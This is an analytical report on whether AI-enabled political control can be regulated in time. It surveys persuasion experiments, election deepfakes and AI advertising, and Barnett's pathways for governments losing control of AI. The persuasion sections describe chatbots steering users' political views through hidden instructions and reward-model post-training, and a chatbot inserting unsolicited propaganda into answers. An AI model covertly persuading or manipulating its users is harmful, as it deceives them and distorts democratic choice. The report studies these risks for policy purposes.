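# Whether AI-enabled control of society and democracy can be prevented once the capability exists

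## What AI-enabled control means, and why the timing of regulation is hard

AI-enabled control is the use of artificial intelligence by a company, a government, a faction or a foreign state to decide political outcomes that citizens would otherwise decide. These outcomes include who wins an election, whether a law passes, whether the public accepts a result and whether a ruler has to leave office. Since at least 2019, politicians and researchers have warned that safeguards have to come early, because a society already under this kind of influence may no longer be able to protect itself. Their warning depends on the idea of a regulatory window, the period in which a legislature can still adopt a rule against a use of AI, enforce it and make it work without excessive burden.

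Election campaigns and foreign states use AI from outside the government they hope to influence. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign for the US Republican presidential nomination released a video with AI-generated photos that appeared to show his rival Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser during the covid pandemic. Lindsay Gorman, a researcher at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, cited the video that August in The Hill's *We can't let AI take over the 2024 election*. A fake recording of a candidate also went viral during Slovakia's 2023 election (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). Campaigns and foreign states can be considered together because voters often cannot tell which of them made such a recording.

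AI companies differ from other users because they own the systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. Governments can also use AI against their own citizens. The Dutch state used an automated system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud until a court ruled in 2020 that it violated human rights, because its workings were opaque and it disproportionately targeted low-income communities.

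None of these cases amounts to AI-enabled control in the full sense, because a misleading video or a fraud detector does not by itself decide an election or keep anyone in office. The cases do show who has the motive and the tools, and they differ in who would have to step in. A legislature can act against a foreign forger without his consent, though it may never catch him. It is in a weaker position against a company whose products its own agencies use, and weaker still against an executive that commands the police, since even the Dutch ruling worked because the government obeyed it.

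### What "too late" means

An AI system becomes politically important in three stages, and "too late to regulate" means something different at each. The first is capability, when the system can perform a task. The second is deployment, when someone puts it to real use. The third is entrenchment, when institutions or interests have come to depend on it.

Once a capability has spread, it is too late to keep the tool out of the world. Deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) reached that point early, though rules on how people use them were still possible. In June 2019, Adam Schiff, then chair of the US House intelligence committee, told a hearing that the tools were already "readily available and accessible to both experts and novices" (Schiff (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*).

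A rule that takes effect after a capability is deployed comes too late for the people already affected. Schiff considered the matter urgent because someone who watches a fake and later learns the truth may never quite lose the bad impression. A law passed the year after an election does not rerun it, but it can protect the next one. The regulatory lag measures this delay as the time from the first documented political use of a capability to the date a rule on it takes effect. The lag is negative if the rule came first.

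Entrenchment is worse because everyone may know what the right rule would be, while the people who would have to pass it rely on the system or owe their position to it. The extreme case is lock-in, in which citizens can no longer remove those in power, or their values, by ordinary political means. Evidence that a capability exists is very weak evidence that entrenchment has happened, but it is easy to mistake one for the other.

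### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Deciding when to regulate a technology was a problem long before AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, set out the standard version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, when society could control a technology, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

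Regulators first face an information problem, because they cannot see the effects of a technology until people use it widely. Later they face a power problem, because firms, customers and public agencies have arranged their affairs around the technology and will resist changing it. In the meantime the "control cost" rises, which is Collingridge's term for the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be a mistake. He thought this cost was highest for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also thought competition between firms or states makes things worse, because rivals stop looking for alternatives and race to perfect the same approach. Most of these conditions apply to the building of AI data centres.

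Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He wanted societies to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, by keeping several technical options alive, avoiding large fixed costs when the consequences of a mistake are unknown, and continuing to monitor a technology after it is in use. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this advice. The advice matters here because acting early in Collingridge's sense means protecting the ability to change course, a more modest aim than writing the definitive rule in advance.

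Rules, like technologies, can be hard to change once they are in place. Eguiluz and colleagues regard the European Union's AI Act, a general law that sorts AI systems by risk, as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma because it lets regulators act early and keep learning, for instance through "sandboxes" in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warn in *The closing window for AI governance* (2025) that the Act may be premature, may tie institutions to a path that AI does not follow, and will be difficult to amend. If they are right about the last point, regulators who act early may still struggle to correct mistakes they discover later.

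A separate complaint, known as the pacing problem, is that law changes more slowly than technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the case that technologies from computing to gene sequencing have developed at an accelerating pace. It also includes Marchant's evidence, which gets less attention, that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades. Even a careful statute can lock in a standard that later changes. The US Congress tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically.

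The speed of AI adoption appears to support the complaint. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook needed four and a half years, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law. The AI Act took over three years to pass, and ChatGPT appeared while it was still being negotiated. User counts are a poor measure of political effect, though, because asking for recipes or homework help does not threaten a constitution, however many people do it.

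*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) distinguishes two problems that people often conflate, treating the pacing problem as one that compounds Collingridge's dilemma. A legislature that could pass a good law in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but in the technology's first year it still would not know what the law ought to forbid. The title of Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for speed. Speed helps once the harm is visible, but it does not solve the information problem of knowing what to forbid before then.

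*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly accelerates activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. For example, the Dutch court stopped SyRI under human-rights law, without needing an AI statute.

The evidence in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests that since 1980 the dilemma has held up better as a description of why regulation is difficult than as a prediction that it will fail. Pollution regulation typically lagged and then caught up, as when industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Nuclear power, Collingridge's own leading case, acquired a strong safety record, partly because the danger was concentrated in a small number of facilities run by technically competent organisations. But the article also finds that regulators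 handle some kinds of risk badly, including risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, and risks from technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different things, such as AI. AI-enabled control has both features. Catching up also counts as success only where the damage is gradual and reversible. The article states this condition for damage to nature, and damage to a constitution may not meet it.

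### The closing-window argument

The case for regulating first goes beyond Collingridge. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems able to decide political outcomes are coming, or already exist.
2. Their use weakens the means by which a society would regulate them: fair elections, a legislature able to act against powerful interests, officials who can refuse an order.
3. That weakening is hard to reverse.
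4. Therefore the rules must be in force before the systems are in use.

The second premise is what makes this problem new. Car makers lobbied against emission limits, but car exhaust did not affect how votes were counted. If AI-enabled control works at all, it affects the institutions that would pass and enforce regulation, so regulation might not catch up after a lag as it has in the past.

Each premise requires different evidence. The first can be tested with experiments on how far AI can shift people's opinions, and with what happened in elections where someone tried to use it that way. The second combines several mechanisms that could fail independently. Fake accounts might simulate a public consensus or spread distrust of a vote count. AI companies might gain influence over legislators through money, or over agencies that come to depend on the companies. Rulers might use AI to replace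 the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation they now need, and CFG warns that developers could engineer AI workforces "for singular loyalty". Evidence on the third premise comes from what happens to an AI model after it has spread, and from whether societies managed to regulate earlier technologies late.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also assumes that a rule written before anyone has seen AI used for control would restrict the right things, which the information problem gives us reason to doubt, and that the rule would last. A faction strong enough to block a new law may be strong enough to repeal or ignore an old one, so an early rule protects people only if something makes it hard to undo. The best available check on both assumptions is what governments have done about AI in elections and surveillance, before or after its use.

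### A window that keeps closing

In 2019, Schiff said social media companies should adopt policies on deepfakes immediately, not in 2021 after fakes had polluted the 2020 election, because "by then, it will be too late."

Four years later Gorman wrote in The Hill that there was still time for basic rules on political AI before the presidential election on 5 November 2024, "but the window is closing fast". She asked Congress to require disclosure of AI-generated material in political advertising, and technology companies and news outlets to adopt technical records showing how an image had been altered. She said campaigns could pledge to label their AI content and the executive branch should set up a rapid coordination cell. That autumn, Kreps and Kriner (2023) warned in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that mistrust would mount if nobody acted.

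The 2025 CFG analysis also describes a window for action, but a much broader one. Drawing on a set of scenarios about AI's future, it says the window for shaping the outcome is "rapidly narrowing". This window covers governance frameworks, safety standards and society's adaptation generally, and has no closing date. The analysis recommends building capacity through more technical expertise inside government, policy processes that can adapt quickly, and better foresight. It also observes that concentration of power falls outside the AI Act's scope. Yet CFG's researchers suspect that meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after serious incidents. This sits awkwardly with their call for urgency, because it implies that they half expect leaders to ignore the advice to act before harm occurs, at least at the international level.

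Gorman's version has one clear advantage over CFG's because it gave a date against which it could be tested. That date has passed. In January 2026, *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) described political players and advocacy groups using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, so deployment was well under way. In September, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei, 2026) said it was "not too late", and two days later *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) reported that US lawmakers wanted guardrails before the November midterms.

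Seven years of this do not refute the claim, since a window can narrow for a long time before it closes. They do suggest that each deadline marked only the end of the chance to protect one election, because a legislature can usually still protect the next. Judging whether the regulatory window itself has closed requires a test, and the definition provides most of it.

The window for a rule has closed when three conditions all hold. First, the legislature can no longer adopt the rule, the state can no longer enforce it, or enforcing it would no longer reduce the harm without burdens the public would reject. Second, the spread or use of the AI is a cause of that failure. Third, the failure has outlasted a full electoral cycle in which voters could have corrected it.

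Condition (b) excludes ordinary political defeats, since bills fail every year for reasons unrelated to AI. Condition (c) distinguishes a setback from entrenchment. The test applies to one rule at a time, because the window can be open for one rule and closed for another even within a single technology. Congress had the same power to require labels on AI-generated political advertisements on 6 November 2024 as it did two days earlier, so the window for Gorman's disclosure rule was still open. The window for a rule meant to keep deepfake tools out of private hands had very likely closed before Schiff spoke.

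Because the test requires waiting out an electoral cycle, it can confirm only late, perhaps too late to be useful, that the window for regulation has closed. Barnett, who writes about catastrophically dangerous AI rather than elections, finds no clear "points of no return" and for that reason advises governments to act early. For political uses, Collingridge's control cost offers an earlier signal. One can count the actors a regulator would have to reach and the public bodies that would lose a service they rely on if the rule took effect, and estimate how long repair would take. If those figures rise from year to year, the window is narrowing, even if no one can say when it will close.

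## How well AI persuades people, and what it has done in elections

The case for regulating first starts from the premise that AI can already decide political outcomes, or soon will be able to. The most direct way to decide an election is to change how people vote. In experiments where tens of thousands of people discussed politics with chatbots, their opinions shifted considerably. But few people have such conversations outside the experiments, and nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed who won an election.

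### What a conversation can do in an experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) was the largest study of its kind up to 2025. It tested 19 large language models (the systems that run chatbots) on 707 political issues, with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. In the treatment group, researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position. The control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the two groups' average final ratings measures how far the persuasion moved opinion.

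Averaged over the conditions tested, the gap was 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, it was 15.2 points. An average gap of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved about nine points or that a few people moved much further while most didn't move, so it doesn't show what share of people changed sides. Participants could have left after two turns and kept their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

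The researchers also examined what makes one model more persuasive than another, which matters for regulation because it determines who can build a persuasive one. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation associated with a gain of 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, equal in size and released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The versions differed only in their post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training, and OpenAI does not disclose its post-training methods. A company's chatbot can therefore become noticeably more persuasive from one release to the next without any outsider knowing why.

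Hackenburg and colleagues then post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model selected the one with the best predicted result. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. For Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, achieved almost nothing. The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to the big commercial systems, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to leave much choice.

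The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. The researchers told them to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a technique human campaigners use to draw out a voter's personal experience). Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

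Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers told some models what the participant already thought and why, and in some versions added details such as age, ideology and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% of them accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Under those conditions, the models made about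 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that lying does not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims look like a by-product of producing so many claims so fast. If so, a law against false political statements might reduce the false claims in these conversations without making them much less persuasive.

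Most of these 707 issues were policies that people may never have thought hard about. Voters usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* the same month, tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates during live campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for campaign advertisements. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters on the opposing side by about 10 points. The study also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The effects were smallest in the US presidential race, as might be expected when Americans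 had been hearing about Trump as a politician for nine years. Like the British ones, these experiments suggested that chatbots persuaded mainly by making factual claims. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Studies of newer models also find that AI can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted that AI could beat even elite human persuaders, because no person can produce information as quickly. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported that result for written conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested recent models directly against standard campaign advertisements, whereas earlier researchers had taken their advertising figures from older studies. They concluded that AI can be a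 powerful alternative to the advertisements. Evidence from controlled conversations therefore indicates that AI already has the capability to persuade.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A case closer to real life came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. These claims were hard to miss, and a company that wanted to influence its users would presumably try to be more subtle. Until late 2026 nobody had measured how well subtle influence would work.

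Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It offered web search, voice conversation and most other features of commercial chatbots, and ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. The voters' self-rated trust in it rose slightly over that time.

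The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session. The second group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but ended the eight weeks with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in the earlier experiments.

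Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation is based on how widely people's answers differ, which allows comparison between different scales. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. On that measure, the open conversation shifted 21% of the vote, while stealth persuasion shifted about 1%, an estimate whose margin of error includes zero.

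After five weeks, the chatbot used for hidden persuasion had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in its group. The researchers had expected it to reach nearly everyone, so they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversation topics to the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject at least once. The chatbot still raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen basic income because everyday conversations about jobs and money often lead to it. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%.

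The arguments were scarce, and they also had little effect on the people who did hear them. The researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those people, still far below 0.36. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but their views changed no more. A typical stealth conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, while the open one contained 212 words, all on that subject.

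The tenfold gap somewhat overstates the difference, because participants answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas the stealth messages might have reached them weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 40% of it would remain after a month. That would be 0.14 standard deviations, still roughly four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth messages. Velez and colleagues found a hint of fading in their own data, since people who happened to have an opening for the subject in the last day before the survey showed an effect of 0.099. This comparison is weaker than the main one because those people were not chosen at random.

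People in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and more inclined to persuade, and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers infer that covert persuasion would lose a company business. But the differences were small, and over the eight weeks the stealth group neither trusted the service less nor used it measurably less. Participants were paid for having at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a good reason to stay. The experiment's only evidence on whether paying customers would leave is what these participants said they intended to do.

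The experiment is good evidence that a discreet change to a chatbot's instructions achieves little in two months. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot whose owner has trained it to persuade and whose users have relied on it for years. Some conditions made persuasion easier than it would normally be, since few Americans have settled views on basic income and the researchers altered the platform to create openings for persuasion. Other conditions limited it. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did no post-training for persuasion, which made a large difference in the British experiments. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

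### From one conversation to an electorate

The experiments measure what happens to a person who has the conversation. For an election one also needs to know how many voters have it and how much of the effect lasts until they vote. A rough estimate multiplies the three:

shift in the whole electorate = effect on those reached × share of voters reached × share of the effect that persists

A reasonable starting figure for the share reached is 8%, the Pew Research Center's October 2026 figure for US adults who use chatbots for election information. A persistence factor of 0.4 fits the one-month result of Hackenburg and colleagues. Multiplying both by the 21-point shift from an open conversation gives 21 × 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.67 percentage points.

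| Kind of persuasion | Effect on those reached | Share reached | Persistence | Shift in the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation on a ballot-style question (Velez and colleagues) | 21 percentage points | 8% | 0.4 | 0.67 percentage points |
| One open conversation about a presidential candidate (Lin and colleagues) | 3.9 points on a 100-point scale | 8% | 0.4 | 0.12 points on that scale |
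| Eight weeks of stealth (Velez and colleagues) | 1 percentage point | 8% | 1, since the measurement came at the end | 0.08 percentage points |

All three results are illustrative, and the first is probably too high. It assumes that everyone who asks a chatbot about the election gets a sustained argument, and that every chatbot argues for the same side. The experiment also gave each person the case against their own opinion, whereas a real campaign argues for one side and directs part of its effort at people who already agree. Even so, 0.67 points would have been enough to change the presidential result in several US states in 2016 and 2020.

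The share of voters reached is the most important number to track because it has the most room to grow. If half of all voters had one openly persuasive conversation, the estimate in the first row would be 4.2 points, enough to decide many elections. Timing could also matter, since the effect of a conversation the night before the vote has little time to fade, while the effect of an earlier one may have months.

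Pew's 8% is compatible with evidence that few chatbot conversations are about politics. According to Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Pew counts people, while Anthropic counts conversations, so someone who has several hundred conversations in a year and asks about the election in one of them is included in Pew's figure but barely affects Anthropic's. The experimenters also needed only one conversation. Neither figure shows how many election conversations were long enough to resemble an experiment and how many were quick questions about polling hours.

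### What has happened in elections so far

In actual elections, AI has mostly been used to make recordings, pictures and videos rather than to converse with voters. The best-known case is an audio clip that spread online in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist, Monika Tódová, how to rig the vote. Both said it was a fake. The clip came out during the legal pause in campaign coverage before polling day, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party then lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, and some commentators abroad called it the first election that a deepfake had swung.

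Researchers who looked more closely doubted this. De Nadal and Jančárik argued in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that the story ignored the conditions that had already made many Slovaks receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. The margin is another reason for caution. Smer won by about five points, so to account for its lead, the clip would have had to move roughly one voter in forty from Šimečka's party to Fico's. That is possible, but nobody measured who heard the clip or what they would otherwise have done, and an election has no control group. The Slovak case shows that someone was willing to use a fake just before the vote, but it can't establish how well the fake worked.

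AI-generated content appears to have been less common in the 2024 elections than many had expected. There were incidents, such as a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated Joe Biden's voice, and Romania annulled a presidential vote over an alleged covert online campaign. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertisements, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Meta said after that year's major elections that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but the figure is consistent with the advertising count.

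Spending on AI advertisements was far higher in the 2026 US midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan group had identified 33 AI advertisements by May, with about $20 million behind them. By early September there were 164, and spending was just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). By 11 October there were 220, and spending had reached $137 million. The total reported after the election was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

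The researchers find AI advertisements by following news reports, looking for disclaimers and having staff watch for signs of AI in the pictures, so they miss some. They also count any advertisement that AI generated or enhanced, from an invented speech by an opponent to a synthetic handshake used in place of stock footage. The $187 million is a small part of American campaign spending. In two weeks that autumn, advertisers spent about $463 million on US Senate races alone, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

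Many of the advertisements did not try to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appearing as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. Others were closer to the fakes that Schiff and Gorman had warned about. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban such deepfakes by law. More than 70% of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan group had found by October did not disclose the use of AI. Three years after Gorman asked Congress for a disclosure rule, there was still no federal requirement.

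Election results alone do not show whether the advertisements worked. Hilton lost, but his advertising may still have gained him votes. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending up to October, so a simple comparison of races with and without AI advertisements would mostly compare Republican campaigns that had money to spare with everyone else. Market research provides at most weak evidence. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people, but people can believe an advertisement they dislike, and attack advertisements do not depend on being liked.

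Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, is more concerned about effects that would not show up in vote counts. He told Rogelberg that candidates may have to spend their time denying things they never said, and that a false claim can influence voters even when they know AI made the video. Some voters, unsure what is real, may give up on judging and believe nothing. The worry is plausible, but Ridout offered it as a warning, without measurements.

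### The dispute over what weak effects mean

Some researchers have argued since the first wave of alarm that people overrate the danger, including Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that making false content cheaper to produce would change little, because the internet already holds more misinformation than anyone could read, and most of it goes to a small minority who want it. They also doubted that more realistic fakes would make much difference, because a crude fake or an old photograph with a new caption is enough to convince people inclined to believe it. They expected personalised messages to have little effect too.

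Evidence since then has mostly supported the sceptics. The 2024 elections passed with little AI content. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising messages hardly made them more persuasive, and the stealth experiment then showed how rarely a chatbot gets the chance to persuade. Kalla, one of the researchers behind that experiment, and David Broockman had earlier reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and found minimal effects on voters' choices in general elections. Because decades of expensive campaigning have moved so few people, there is good reason to ask why AI should be any different.

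In the 2026 midterms, 90% of AI advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, so there were few rival ones to offset them. This counts, at least for now, against the argument sceptics sometimes make that rival campaigns will use the same tools and cancel each other out. Ridout attributed the imbalance to the Republican Party's friendlier view of the technology. But attitudes to AI are changing even among Republicans, as Rogelberg pointed out, so the imbalance may not last.

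The main reply to the sceptics is that the record of advertising, including fake clips, is weak evidence of how persuasive a long conversation can be. An advertisement lasts thirty seconds and cannot respond to objections, while a chatbot can address whatever objection the voter raises and continue for as long as the voter is interested. Lin and colleagues' comparison with campaign advertisements supports this view, as does the finding that AI can out-argue experts.

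The reply is partly right, but a comparison in the British experiments weakens it. Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message, a difference of 2.9 points, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. That is far more than a campaign manager would expect from a real leaflet or advertisement. A large part of the effect in these experiments therefore seems to come from the setting, in which people have agreed to give their attention and state their opinion straight afterwards. Conversation does add to the effect, but by much less than the difference between a paid participant and a distracted voter. The effect of conversation should also shrink outside the laboratory.

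Whether people will choose to have long political conversations with AI remains in dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues called this perhaps the most important limit on their results. Velez and colleagues agree that such conversations are rare today and that opportunities for them may grow as people rely on chatbots for more of their daily lives. They also point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. Persuaders also don't have to wait for voters to open a chatbot. They can use AI swarms (many AI-run accounts that coordinate while appearing to be independent people) to start the conversation on social media, though the stealth experiment did not test this.

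The timing of regulation depends heavily on who is doing the persuading. A company that steers its users through a popular chatbot has to do it in the chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send the same questions every week and look for answers that become more political. A steady push to the left or right across many subjects would be easier to detect than one on a single issue. Auditors could begin these checks after the steering had started, so deployment alone would not make it too late for a rule against it. The small Llama model in the British experiments is a harder case. Anyone with modest resources can download it, train it to persuade about as well as a leading commercial system did in 2024, and run it privately, where auditors would not know to look.

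## Why a capability is hard to withdraw once it has spread

Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights. If investigators found someone running a version trained to persuade voters, a court could order that person to stop, but nobody could recall every copy of the model, because no one keeps a list of them.

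Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined how governments could lose control of AI in this way. MIRI favours far stricter limits on AI than any government has adopted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on the subject concludes that the only way to avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. Barnett asks whether governments that delay building the switch could still build it later.

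He is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning those that could cause harm on a huge scale, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He discusses political manipulation only as something AI companies might use to resist regulation, so some of his conclusions may not apply to elections or rulers.

### Barnett's pathways

Keeping the option to restrain AI means, for Barnett, that major governments "would retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to see further development as too risky. The scheme he has in mind is based on a treaty he drafted with Scher, Abecassis and others in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move large clusters of AI chips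 into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett lists fifteen ways this scheme could fail, in four groups. Governments might lose track of the chips. The limit might stop working because researchers learn to train powerful models with less computation or across many small sites. Someone might build or release a dangerous model anyway. Or restraint might become politically unattractive, for instance because the economy has come to depend on AI. He also rates how easily governments could reverse each failure.

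| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Ways round chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
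| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run and copy themselves | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

All three pathways that involve a dangerous model are in the worst column, but none of the political pathways are. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, but they are in tension with the argument that society must regulate AI before anyone uses it for political control. That argument depends on political damage being hard to undo, and Barnett thinks governments could reverse even the influence of AI companies. His rating is reasonable for lobbying in a country where voters can still replace the legislature, but it would be wrong for a company that had used its models to decide who sat in the legislature.

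Of the pathways that make a capability hard to withdraw, the release of a model applies most directly to political control, because a published model is equally hard to recall whether people use it for propaganda or for weapons. More efficient training also applies, because it brings every capability within reach of more people. Dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies apply too, since neither requires a catastrophically dangerous model.

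The pathways that involve international inspection matter much less for election law. One catastrophically dangerous model in any country could threaten all the others, so Barnett's scheme must include nearly every state and miss very few violations. A country can ban its own parties from impersonating their opponents without inspecting other countries' data centres, and the ban is useful even if some people break it. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less certainty, such as those that regulate through legal liability.

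### Why training is easier to police than use

A company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A regulator who wants to stop a training run therefore has few places to inspect.

A trained model's weights are stored as a file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as an open-weight model in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with a fast home connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about three and a half hours and keep it on a single hard drive.

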